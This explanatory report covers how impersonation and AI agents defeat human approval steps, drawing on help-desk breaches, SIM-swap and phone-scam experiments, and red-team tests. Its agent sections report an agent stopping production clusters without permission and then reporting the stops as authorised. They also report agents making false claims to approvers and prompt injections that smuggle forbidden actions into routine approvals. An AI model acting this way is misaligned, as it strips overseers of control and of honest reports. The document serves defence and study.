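# Protecting human approval steps from AI agents that impersonate trusted colleagues

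## What is a human approval step, and how can impersonation defeat it?

A human approval step holds a risky action until a person approves or rejects it. Banks use them for large transfers and IT departments for password resets. Companies now also use them for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, for example by sending mail, moving money or changing files. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey of 21 production agent systems, 15 of which relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. The requester is the party asking for an action, and the approver is the party who must allow it, usually a person but sometimes a program standing in for one.

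An approval step fails when the approver approves something that nobody with the authority wanted. Impersonation is an easy way to cause this, because an attacker who can persuade the approver does not have to break any software.

Suppose a help-desk worker answers a call and recognizes a colleague's voice. He says he is locked out of his account and asks her to reset his login. Elsewhere in the building, an AI agent that processes invoices shows an accounts employee a request to approve a supplier payment that "finance has already cleared". Both employees have handled many requests like these, and nearly all were genuine.

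The case is made up, but the ingredients are current. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) describes scammers who clone the voices of trusted contacts to get employees to open up internal systems. And although the two approvers seem to have quite different jobs, they have to settle the same three questions:

- Who is asking?
- What exactly will happen after a yes?
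- Does the person named in the request want it to happen?

For the help-desk worker, the named person is the colleague who owns the account, and for the accounts employee, it is the person in finance who supposedly approved the payment.

People easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all of them. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that authorises its AI agent to draft an event brief but requires separate approval to publish it. Another agent that presses for more than a draft may be honest about its identity and still have no authority to ask. Knowing what will happen isn't enough either. The accounts employee may see the right supplier and amount on his screen even though finance never cleared the payment. Kodathala and colleagues' design tightly controls what the approver sees, but they concede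 that a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays accurately.

### The call to the help desk

A help desk is the team employees contact when an account or computer stops working. Its staff are there to get people working again, and a caller can exploit that. "Helpdesks want to be helpful," says Tom Roberts, who leads the response team at New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in the centre's notice *Attack on the helpdesk*. He wants them to insist on adequate verification before they change anyone's login.

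The caller uses pretexting, which means inventing an identity and a situation to make a request seem legitimate. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson explain that the identity is one the target already trusts to some degree, and the situation gives a reason for the call. They also point out that a live conversation presses people to answer at once, whereas an email would give them time to think. According to TechTarget's summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report, pretexting was the way in for only 6% of breaches, but Verizon gave it its own category because of its role in high-profile ransomware cases.

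Voice phishing, or vishing, is pretexting by telephone or voice message. The voice may be AI-generated (FBI, 2025), and synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person is called a voice clone. Vishing does not require AI, though. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a hacker used a phone call and a fake login page to breach the Dutch telecoms company Odido in 2026 and take the data of more than six million people.

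Companies try to make stolen passwords less useful with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two or more kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a device. A passkey goes further because it is a cryptographic credential, held on a device, that signs only for the genuine site. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, define phishing resistance as protection that works "without reliance on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. Even a tired or flustered employee cannot read a passkey out over the phone.

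But account recovery, which restores access to someone who has lost a password or device, has to work without the proof that normally protects the account, so anyone who gets through it can skip the other checks. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, a report by the login software company Okta, describes callers who persuade the help desk to reset a password and then register their own MFA device. In July 2025, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a similar pattern to their joint advisory (2023). In other attacks that Okta tracks, intruders use stolen credentials to add their own passkey, which the system then accepts as valid.

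When the help-desk worker is asked to "reset his login", she is deciding who will control the account. NIST recognises four kinds of recovery: codes the user saved earlier, codes sent to an address the user registered, codes sent to trusted contacts, and a repeat of the original identity check. It lets an organisation add another method, such as a conversation with a support agent, but only based on a documented risk analysis. It also bars voice comparison as a biometric, and a familiar voice is the only evidence the help-desk worker in the example has.

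What she could use is an out-of-band check, meaning confirmation over a channel that the requester did not choose and does not control. The plainest version is a callback, where she hangs up and rings the number already on file. (NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* uses "out-of-band" more narrowly, for a device that the user controls and the verifier reaches over a separate channel, and rules out email for the purpose.)

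It is easy to forget that an identity check must use a channel the attacker doesn't control. Kodathala and colleagues recount an episode from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers spent two weeks acting as attackers against AI agents. Two agents rightly treated an email as suspicious, but then tried to verify their owner's identity by messaging the owner's chat account, which an attacker might already have controlled. A help-desk worker makes the same mistake by asking a caller for a number to call back.

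### The agent's payment

The accounts employee has to judge a tool call, which is one specific action by an agent with its exact arguments, such as recipient and amount. Whether he gets to judge it depends on the software. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes a test in which several agent programs were given the same task, deleting a note, under their default settings. When the tool had no confirmation step, Opencode and four developer kits deleted the note without asking. Two other programs, Crush and Codex CLI, showed the user a dialog before sending any deletion request. Codex CLI refused the task when it ran with nobody there to approve.

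The request can also originate outside the company. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and these divert the agent from its user's purpose. The attacker needs no access to the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) assumes only that the attacker can post a review comment or send an email that the agent will later retrieve. In another test in *When Neither Side Confirms*, the user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one of them, and the returned list contained an added instruction to delete the tax records too. Injected text can also make the kind of claims a pretexter makes. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, includes the claim that the user has already consented, which is similar to "finance has already cleared it".

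The resulting approval request can look routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an unremarkable name. Sending it is forbidden because of the data the agent copied several steps earlier, where the approver isn't looking. In a small test, 20 volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of each action, and they approved 55% of the requests they should have refused.

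### Impostors, hijacked agents and overreaching agents

The source of a false request matters. An impostor is an outsider who uses AI to pose as an insider, such as a caller with a cloned voice. A hijacked agent belongs to the organisation and has genuine credentials, but an outsider has taken control of it, typically by prompt injection. An overreaching agent wrongly claims or assumes authority with no outside attacker involved.

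Overreach is probably the least familiar of these. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a test in which a model called Gemma-4, acting as an operations assistant, had to cut a cloud bill from $8,240 a month to below $5,000. Its instructions required prior approval for anything that touched production systems. The agent stopped a reserved development cluster and a production cluster without permission, got approval afterwards, and reported the stops as authorised. By the bill's figures, stopping the development cluster alone would have saved $3,400 and met the target. The agent's report would have misled a manager as surely as one written by a criminal. This is one hand-picked episode, so it can't show how often such overreach happens.

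In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents seek approval for requests that deserved rejection. The agents sometimes made false claims even when their instructions allowed only honest persuasion. The researchers counted an agent's false statements about its own abilities or access as false claims. The results don't carry over directly to a person dealing with an ordinary agent, because the researchers told the agents to apply influence and the approver was another AI model.

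*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, lists spoofing (presenting credentials that one does not control) and elevation of privilege (exceeding the authority that someone delegated) as separate threats. An identity check can catch spoofing, but not an agent that exceeds its authority while using its own identity.

### Which safeguards work against which requester

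A "yes" in this table means that the safeguard addresses that requester at least partly, though it may still fail.

| Safeguard | Impostor | Hijacked agent | Overreaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the requester's identity | Yes | No | No |
| Detecting cloned voices | Yes | No | No |
| Screening what the agent reads for hidden instructions | No | Yes | No |
| Training and testing the agent not to claim permission it lacks | No | No | Yes |
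| Asking the named person over a separate channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the approver the exact action, in words the requester cannot influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed limits that no request can override | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Identity checks may do harm when an agent has been hijacked, because the agent passes them and the approver becomes less careful. Asking the named person works in more cases because it checks whether that person wants the action. If finance never cleared the payment, finance will say so, whether the false claim came from a criminal, a hidden instruction or the agent's own shortcut. This check takes time, and it works only if finance is told the real supplier and the real amount, so the person asking needs a screen that shows both accurately.

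Fixed limits take some decisions away from the approver. A company might decide that nobody resets an administrator's login over the phone, however good the caller's story. For agents, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests rules that sit outside the AI model and block forbidden actions whatever the model produces. The rules eliminated data theft and unauthorised changes in those tests. They could not stop false content inside permitted actions, such as an untrue report the agent was allowed to write or a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. Such content got through in 23.1% of episodes in one attack setting, although the harm averaged only 0.69 on a ten-point scale because the tools involved were low-severity. If every doubtful action goes to a person, the frequent requests produce approval fatigue, the habit of approving without checking. In the same paper's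 model, a tired reviewer lets more attacks through.

Impersonation is likely to get harder to spot as cloned voices and fluent agents improve. A cautious designer would therefore assume that an impostor can say everything a genuine colleague would say, and ask whether the approval step can still be safe. Passkeys are an encouraging precedent because they protect a login even if the user doesn't notice that a site is fake. Kodathala and colleagues set a similar test for agents, in which an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and the approval covers exactly the action that follows.

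## How have callers talked help desks into giving access?

In the best-documented breaches, some help-desk workers apparently gave callers access without asking for any proof of identity. Others asked questions whose answers the caller could research beforehand, or removed the MFA device that was supposed to protect the account. Workers may also skip a reliable identity check because the caller seems senior or rushed, although examples are surprisingly hard to find in the public record.

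Most of that record comes from the victims, who gain from calling an attack crude when they are suing a contractor and sophisticated when they are answering to customers. Courts and regulators have tested few of these accounts.

### Clorox and the missing identity check

The bleach maker Clorox hired the IT services firm Cognizant in 2013 to run its help desk. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* describes the lawsuit that followed a 2023 attack. Clorox alleges that a cybercriminal called the help desk, claimed to be an employee who had lost access, and asked for a new password and an MFA reset.

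Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* describes several such calls to Cognizant's help desk on 11 August 2023. Clorox says the help desk agents handed out passwords, reset MFA and changed the phone numbers that received login codes by text message. Together, those changes would let a caller log in without anything the real employee knew or owned.

Clorox also says it had given the agents a simple procedure:

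1. Send the caller to MyID, Clorox's own tool for verifying employees and letting them reset their passwords.
2. If MyID is unavailable, ask for the caller's MyID user name and the name of their manager before resetting anything.
3. Afterwards, email both the employee and the manager to confirm the reset.

Clorox says the help desk agents reset the logins without trying to verify who was calling. The National CIO Review's *Security Breached by Complacency* reports that they also failed to notify the employees afterwards. Clorox says this broke its long-standing procedures and a January 2023 policy update.

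Clorox has recordings of the calls, so the evidence is unusually direct. The complaint includes three partial transcripts, which Reuters reviewed for a story published by Insurance Journal as *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*. In one, the caller mentions not having a password, and the help desk agent offers to provide one. Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement requires the full transcripts. She added that if the caller really only had to ask, this was negligence, not social engineering.

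If the agents had followed the procedure, the questions in its second step might have stopped this caller or only slowed the calls down. Those questions are knowledge-based verification, which means checking identity by asking for facts. An outsider can often find out who somebody's manager is, though the user name may have been harder to get. The other two steps look stronger, because MyID would have taken the decision away from the agent and the emails would have given two people a chance to object if they read them in time.

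Clorox puts its losses at $380 million and is also seeking punitive damages. It spent about $49 million repairing the damage, and most of the rest is business it lost while it could not ship its products. Clorox blames the phone calls for only part of the losses. It alleges that Cognizant also botched the recovery, for example by failing to deactivate certain accounts.

Cognizant rejects the blame. In a statement to CRN, quoted in *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, it said Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services which Cognizant reasonably performed". It called Clorox's internal security "inept" and said managing cybersecurity was never Cognizant's job. Cognizant did not discuss the individual calls in the statement.

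Both companies could be partly right. Resetting a login is a security decision, whatever the contract calls the service. But if a few mistaken resets can bring down a company's operations, the company also has problems outside its help desk.

In March 2026, a California state judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of its suit against Cognizant proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). Clorox had also sued for breach of contract, breach of the covenant of good faith and gross negligence. Clorox still has to prove its case, and the judge did not find that the agents had skipped the checks.

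### Co-op, M&S and questions with findable answers

In the April 2025 attack on the British retailer Co-op, the caller passed a security check. Rob Elsey, the group's chief digital information officer, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the attackers impersonated a colleague and were able to "successfully answer a number of security questions to get their account reset". He did not explain what the questions were or how the attackers knew the answers.

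The approval failed at Co-op because answering the questions correctly did not prove the caller's identity, which is a different problem from the one Clorox alleges. If staff were already following the procedure, telling them to follow it would not have helped, and a more suspicious worker would still have heard correct answers.

The attackers began to misuse the account about an hour after the reset, and Co-op's systems flagged it within minutes, which limited the damage. The company says it stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files for payment). They still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. Co-op had to rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment and ran its food ordering on contingency plans for two weeks.

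Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, had suffered a similar intrusion eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and had that person's details, and the entry involved a third party. M&S discovered them two days later. Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

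He did not say who had approved what, so we can't tell from his testimony exactly what failed at M&S. The mention of personal details suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the check relied on facts about the person. His more useful point may be that some 50,000 people, including outside contractors, work on the company's systems, and an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them. With that many people, a help-desk worker can't recognize every caller's voice.

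### Resets that remove the second factor

*Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (Okta, 2023) describes callers who got around MFA at several of Okta's American customers by having the service desk reset every MFA factor on an account. The callers appeared to already have the passwords or a way to manipulate the login process. They targeted "Super Administrators", the users with the most power over a company's Okta system.

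One such approval can undo many other protections. With a Super Administrator's account, the attackers gave other accounts more privileges and reset existing administrators' authenticators. In some cases they removed the second-factor requirement. They also connected their own login service, which let them enter applications as other employees.

The approval failed when the service desk treated the reset as a repair to one person's login. Because the account was an administrator's, the reset was closer to giving the caller control of the company's systems. Okta recommends limiting help-desk roles so that they cannot change highly privileged administrators' accounts at all. Even a persuasive caller then could not get into those accounts through the help desk.

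Okta dated the activity to between 29 July and 19 August 2023. Two Las Vegas casino companies, Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts, disclosed attacks in September, and Turton, Palmeri and Manson (2023) reported in *Over the past few weeks, MGM and Caesars were both hacked* that the same group was behind both. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, later confirmed to Reuters that the group had hit five Okta clients, including these two, according to Computer Weekly. The group is best known as Scattered Spider, and its members are reportedly in North America and Britain. News reports also link it to the Clorox attack.

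Caesars is the better documented of the two casino cases. In its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for investors, Caesars Entertainment blamed "a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor". The attackers copied its loyalty-programme database, which included driver's licence or social security numbers for many members. A breach notice that Caesars' lawyers submitted to the Office of the Maine Attorney General dates the first access to 18 August and the start of the copying to about 23 August. The case probably involved an MFA reset, but this is unconfirmed because Caesars did not disclose what check, if any, the vendor's staff made.

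Clorox and Co-op are much better evidence than MGM, which people often cite as the textbook help-desk breach. In the well-known MGM story, an attacker found an employee on LinkedIn and then called the help desk. Cyber Security Hub's *A full timeline of the MGM Resorts cyber attack* traces this story to vx-underground, an online group that follows hackers. The account is second-hand and doesn't include what the help desk asked or what it reset.

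The US Department of Justice has charged Thalha Jubair, a British man, over at least 120 intrusions in which victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. Prosecutors allege that nearly all the attacks they described began with a call to a help desk requesting a password reset, according to The Record's *DOJ*, a report on the complaint. They also allege that the intruders targeted the help desk of the US federal courts, then entered a federal judge's account and searched the inbox for subpoenas about themselves.

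These remain allegations. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, reported that Jubair and Owen Flowers pleaded guilty in Britain in June 2026, but that case concerned an attack on Transport for London. Each later received five and a half years in prison, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *To briter dømt for ett av Storbritannias største datainnbrudd noensinne*. Their convictions do not establish how anyone got into the American systems.

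### Twitter and the caller who posed as IT

The callers who breached Twitter in July 2020 reversed the usual roles by posing as the company's IT department and phoning its employees, so they had to persuade the account holders rather than help desk staff.

New York's financial regulator investigated because the attackers had hijacked the accounts of cryptocurrency firms that it supervised. Its findings are the closest thing in these cases to an independent account of what happened. According to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*, the callers offered help with the VPN, the software that employees used to connect to Twitter's network from home. Staff working from home during the pandemic really did have frequent VPN trouble. The callers had also researched employees' jobs and titles, according to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up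 VPN credentials*.

The callers sent employees to a fake login page. As the employees typed in their details, the attackers entered them on the real site, which triggered genuine MFA requests. Some employees approved them, according to Cooley (2020), who summarizes the regulator's report in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. In all, four employees gave up their credentials.

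The approval failed at the MFA request. An employee who approved it probably did so in good faith, since he was trying to log in when it arrived. But the request was for someone else's login, and he had no good way to tell. This doesn't fit neatly with the help-desk failures, because the employee passed the check on the attacker's behalf. Nobody waived it, and the caller did not need to know any secret.

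Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) adds that some of the first employees the attackers deceived had no access to the tools that control users' accounts. The attackers used their logins to study Twitter's internal processes, and then targeted employees who did have access. Help desks that rely on inside knowledge to verify callers are vulnerable to this method, because one ordinary employee's login can give an attacker the facts that make the next call believable.

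The attackers targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them, including accounts of well-known politicians and business leaders. The regulator said they stole about $118,000 in bitcoin, a small sum given their access. It faulted Twitter for weak access controls and for having no chief information security officer at the time.

Much the same method still worked against Odido in 2026.

### Why the person answering gives way

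Help desks usually have to meet speed targets. In *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, McWalters (2026) singles out average handle time, which measures how long a worker spends on each call. Workers do better on this measure if they reset a login straight away than if they verify the caller properly first. McWalters, who writes for Google Cloud, wants companies to drop such targets for any call that involves someone's identity and to reward staff for following the checks.

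The argument is plausible, but he doesn't compare help desks with and without the targets, and none of the companies above has said that call times played a part in its breach.

Outsourcing is a more visible common factor. Cognizant ran the desk for Clorox, a vendor provided IT support for Caesars, and the M&S intrusion involved a third party. A contractor's worker who keeps a genuine employee waiting will hear complaints immediately, but the losses from a wrong reset come later and fall mainly on the client, unless it can recover them in court, as Clorox is trying to do. The client may also know little about what happens on the calls. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that the desk was following the procedure.

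Still, three cases cannot show that outsourced desks fail more often than others. Large companies outsource a lot of IT support, so contractors would be involved in many breaches even if they were no worse at checking callers. Twitter's attackers succeeded by deceiving the company's own employees.

Workers surely do waive checks when a caller pressures them, but the Clorox and Co-op breaches supply no clear example. McWalters opens with a hypothetical senior executive who is locked out of an account and needs it back at once to close a deal. A worker who knows the right check might waive it for such a caller, fearing the consequences of refusing more than those of approving. In the Clorox transcripts, as Reuters described them, the agents complied without needing to be pressed. Elsey said that Co-op's caller answered the questions, and he did not describe anyone waiving them.

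### The calls of 2026 and the evidence for AI voices

Voice phishing accounted for 23% of "cloud-related security incidents", according to McWalters, who cites Google's *M-Trends 2026* report. The figure most likely describes 2025, because these annual reports normally cover the previous year's investigations.

The 23% covers only incidents involving cloud systems, so it doesn't conflict with Verizon's 6% for pretexting. McWalters does not separate calls to help desks from calls to other employees, or human callers from synthetic ones. The figure also doesn't measure how often calls succeed, because calls that a help desk turned away would not normally become incidents.

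He also cites a fall in the median time between a successful intrusion and its hand-off to another attacker, from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. This figure covers intrusions generally, and a hand-off is not yet damage, but it weakens the case for relying on a confirmation email after a reset, such as the one in Clorox's procedure. Co-op's attackers waited about an hour, but defenders can't count on having that long.

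JPMorganChase warned in August 2026 that recent reports pointed to a rise in attacks that rely heavily on voice phishing. Its warning is consistent with Google's, although the bank gave no count and named no victims.

Both companies state as fact that criminals now use cloned voices against employees. McWalters, who is more specific, cites Google's threat researchers and the casework of Mandiant, its incident-response business. He writes that attackers clone voices from executives' public recordings and use them in high-pressure calls to help desks. Google investigates many breaches, so this claim deserves some weight. But he does not identify a case or explain how investigators established that a voice was synthetic.

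There is even less evidence of AI impersonation in the named breaches. Norman told Parliament about impersonation at M&S but did not mention AI. An outside commentator quoted by Computer Weekly speculated that the tactics there "potentially" included deepfake audio or video. The published accounts of the Twitter, Caesars and Clorox attacks do not report a synthetic voice.

Clorox has the recordings, so it might be able to tell whether its caller used a cloned voice. But if its account is right, the answer would make little difference to the defence, because the help desk agents never asked for proof of identity, and that basic check was missing either way. Software that detects cloned voices would have helped only if the voice was cloned.

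## What have field experiments and red-team tests found about who complies?

Experiments in which researchers place impersonation calls themselves are a better guide than breach reports to how often people comply. The researchers also count refusals, whereas breach reports mostly describe calls that worked.

Compliance seems to depend much more on the request, and on the procedure the target is supposed to follow, than on the type of employee. Three experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands used a phone call, an office visit and an email. The target's age and sex had no effect on compliance, according to the thesis abstract in the university's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017). But staff with less than four years' service fell for the email more often.

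### Support agents who moved phone numbers

The experiment closest to a help-desk attack involved mobile carriers. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested whether customer support agents would move a phone number to a new SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to its network. An attacker who gets such a swap receives the victim's calls and text messages, including login codes, so a swap, like an MFA reset, can give the attacker control of an account.

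The researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five American carriers, and used them for at least a week. In the summer of 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and said the SIM card seemed faulty. They played an attacker who started with only the customer's name and phone number. If a representative asked for something that such an attacker could not find out or arrange, the assistants said they had forgotten it or gave a wrong answer. They persisted after failing questions but did nothing else to persuade the representatives.

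The researchers obtained SIM swaps on 39 of the 50 accounts. Customer service agents at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon made the swap on all ten attempts at each carrier, while Tracfone agents made it on six of ten and US Mobile agents on three of ten.

All ten attempts succeeded at each of three companies, so a few careless customer service agents can't explain the result. The agents asked for proof of identity, and the callers supplied it, 21 times by naming recently dialled numbers and nine times by giving details of the last payment. But an outsider can make a call or payment appear on somebody else's account, so the procedure the agents followed could not identify the customer. Co-op's security questions failed in much the same way.

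At Tracfone and US Mobile, nine customer service agents made the SIM swap even though the callers could not answer any of the authentication questions, and the carriers' software did not block them. Clorox says the same thing happened at its help desk, but it makes that claim in a lawsuit, while the researchers had no legal stake in what they reported.

The agents also generally let callers through if they answered one question correctly, even after failing several others. In one call, an AT&T agent told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

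These results are old and narrow. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to verify customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted stricter rules in November 2023. Ordinary contract accounts may have had better protection even in 2019, but the researchers could test only one at each of three carriers.

Lee and colleagues found that about 80% of attempted SIM swaps on their own prepaid accounts succeeded. The FCC's acting chair, quoted on the study's website, took this to be the success rate across the country. The national rate could be lower, because real customers may notice that their phones have gone dead, or higher, because real attackers may have bought more information about their victims.

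### Penetration tests, audits and contests

Companies also hire testers, often called a red team, to attack them. In a penetration test, the testers look for a way in and report how they got in. The published records are vivid, but the testing firms choose which ones to publish.

DirectDefense's *Tales From the Road*, an undated article by a security company, describes two calls to a bank. In one, a tester posing as a contractor asked the IT help desk for a new password and an MFA reset. The worker never checked who was calling, read out a temporary password, and let the tester set up MFA again at the next login.

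In the other call, the tester spoofed the head of IT's phone number and rang the bank's customer service desk. The representative saw the name on the screen and greeted him by it before he had said who he was. He got a customer's email address changed and the reset instructions sent to the new address. A callback would have stopped him, because it would have reached the real head of IT.

Two successful calls at one bank show that these failures can happen and exactly where, but not how common they are. DirectDefense sells this kind of test, so it has a commercial reason to write about calls that succeeded rather than calls that workers refused.

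Larger totals have the same problem. *Positive Technologies Social Engineering Report* (Sjouwerman, 2018) relays a headline figure of 17% of employees falling for simulated attacks, drawn from what Positive Technologies called its ten "largest and most illustrative" client projects in 2016 and 2017. Clients who pay for such tests may be unusually careful or may already suspect a weakness, and the most illustrative projects are unlikely to be typical of the rest. Penetration testers also aim to find a way in rather than to measure how many employees comply, so a test can succeed even if four workers refuse and only the fifth lets the tester in.

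In the telephone contests at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, contestants research a company beforehand, phone its employees in front of an audience, and score points for the details they obtain. A high score shows what a prepared caller can collect from a company, possibly over several calls. It doesn't measure the share of employees who would comply. It is even less informative about the share who would reset a login, because contestants can score points for minor details about the workplace.

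The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had callers pose as the IT help desk. They asked IRS employees to give their user names and change their passwords to ones the callers suggested. In August 2001, 71 of 100 employees were willing to do so. In December 2004, 35 of 100 did, according to TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). In the next test, published in 2007, the number rose to 61 of 102.

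The Senate Finance Committee press release *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS* scaled that last result up to "almost 60,000" of the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors. In at least the 2004 test, the auditors chose whom to call by judgement, not at random, and percentages from a sample chosen that way can't be reliably extended to the whole workforce. Even with a random sample of 102 people, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 50% to 69%.

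The explanations employees gave in 2004 are more useful than the percentages. Some doubted the caller and couldn't find his name, which was fictitious, in the agency's directory, but changed their passwords anyway. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead.

So some of these employees did check, but they went ahead despite a bad result. A second approver doesn't help much either if he knows only what the first one tells him. A manager who hears that "IT needs my password changed" has no better evidence than the employee has, and his approval may remove any doubts the employee still had.

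Only eight of the 102 employees in the last test reported the call as suspicious, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Reporting matters because it can protect everyone the attacker calls next, not just the one account that a refusal protects.

### What the caller wants and who he claims to be

Whether people give a caller personal information depends heavily on what the caller asks for. Harris and colleagues recruited students at the University of California, Irvine, and told them to expect a scam call within three months. Live callers rang 186 of them, using one of 27 scripts that each asked for one piece of personal information. Overall, 58 students (31%) gave it, but the rate varied widely by request.

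| Information requested | Students called | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 |
| Computer's IP address | 18 | 4 |
| Car licence plate number | 16 | 3 |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 |

The 31% therefore depends partly on what information the researchers chose to request. It would have been alarmingly high if they had asked everyone for an email address, which anyone could usually find in the campus directory, and reassuringly low if they had asked only for Social Security numbers.

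Password resets are a problem for help desks because they can feel more like giving out an email address than a Social Security number. Workers handle resets every day and don't give up any of their own information.

The caller's story mattered too. Callers claiming to be from the registrar's office succeeded in 37 of 85 calls, compared with 18 of 51 for the campus IT office and only 3 of 50 for the parking office. The parking story made no sense for many of the students who got it, since just 62% of them owned or could use a car.

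Real attackers might have succeeded more often. The researchers recorded a failure if a student's questions forced the caller too far off the script, whereas a criminal would improvise. But it would be rash to apply the figures to an office, because the participants were volunteers with an average age of 19 who had agreed to receive a deceptive call, and the calls came from a genuine campus number.

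In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues had a machine dial 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University without giving any warning. It played a recorded message asking the listener to key in the last four digits of a Social Security number. The message had ten versions, each sent to 300 phones. The researchers recorded only whether someone pressed a digit.

In total, 148 people entered digits. After removing those who later said they had not believed the call, the researchers counted 111 as "possibly tricked", or 3.7% of the phones dialled. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been much higher. Some people may also have made up the digits they entered.

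The scam call possibly tricked 31 of 300 people when the recipient's screen showed the name of an official-sounding university office, and 21 of 300 when it showed only a number. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.147). The paper's significance test therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that spoofed caller ID, a false name or number on the screen, was a key reason people fell for the scam.

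Claiming to be an insider had a much clearer effect. Calls from a supposed university payroll office possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, even with no caller name displayed, while calls from the supposed IRS tricked 3 of 600. The payroll calls also displayed a local area code, which could have helped, but IRS calls with a local area code tricked only 6 of 300. Several people told the researchers they already knew the IRS doesn't make calls like this, and far fewer would have heard a public warning about their own payroll office.

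For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers displayed the name of an office they had invented rather than imitate a contact the recipients knew, so their findings don't show that a false name on the screen is harmless. DirectDefense's tester appeared as a specific senior colleague, which is a different and probably more powerful deception.

*A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) reports an experiment in which female colleagues whom the targets knew phoned 50 employees for a friendly chat and tried to obtain their online banking logins. Sixteen employees gave both user name and password, eight gave only the user name, and 26 gave nothing. Tu and colleagues rightly point out that this resembles an insider attack more than impersonation.

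Because the callers were real colleagues, the test gives a rough idea of what a perfect imitation of a colleague might achieve. About a third of the employees gave a caller they knew their full banking login, although it took three or four contacts. Half of the employees refused, so they seem to have had a rule about passwords that didn't depend on who was asking.

Seniority has had less effect in experiments than its reputation suggests. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to ask 118 university employees for their office keys. Half the visitors tried using authority, which made no significant difference. But I would not expect the same result in every workplace, because an employee who refuses a stranger probably has less to fear than a help-desk worker who refuses a locked-out executive.

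People are bad at predicting how they would react. In an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullée describes a survey of Dutch academic researchers in which none expected to install software for a stranger on the phone and 3% thought they would hand over an office key. In his experiments, 40% of employees who had received no warning installed the software and 59% handed over the key. Some gave away a whole key ring, including the keys to their home and car.

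This is a reason to be careful with *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), in which participants answered yes or no to staged requests. Phone requests succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for emails, and distrust was the most common reason for refusing a call. People may well have grown warier of calls since Bullée's experiments, but it is also easier to refuse a staged request than a helpful person waiting on the line.

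### How long a warning lasts

In the office-keys experiment, the researchers also tested a warning by giving about half the employees, chosen at random, material on how such deceptions work and how to respond. Of the warned employees, 37.0% still handed their keys to a stranger, compared with 62.5% of the others. That is a large effect for a cheap measure, and the random assignment makes it fairly convincing.

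The later thesis reports 162 people in this experiment, with rates of 37% and 59%. The rate for warned employees matches the earlier figure to one decimal place, so the thesis probably adds more unwarned employees rather than a second test of the warning.

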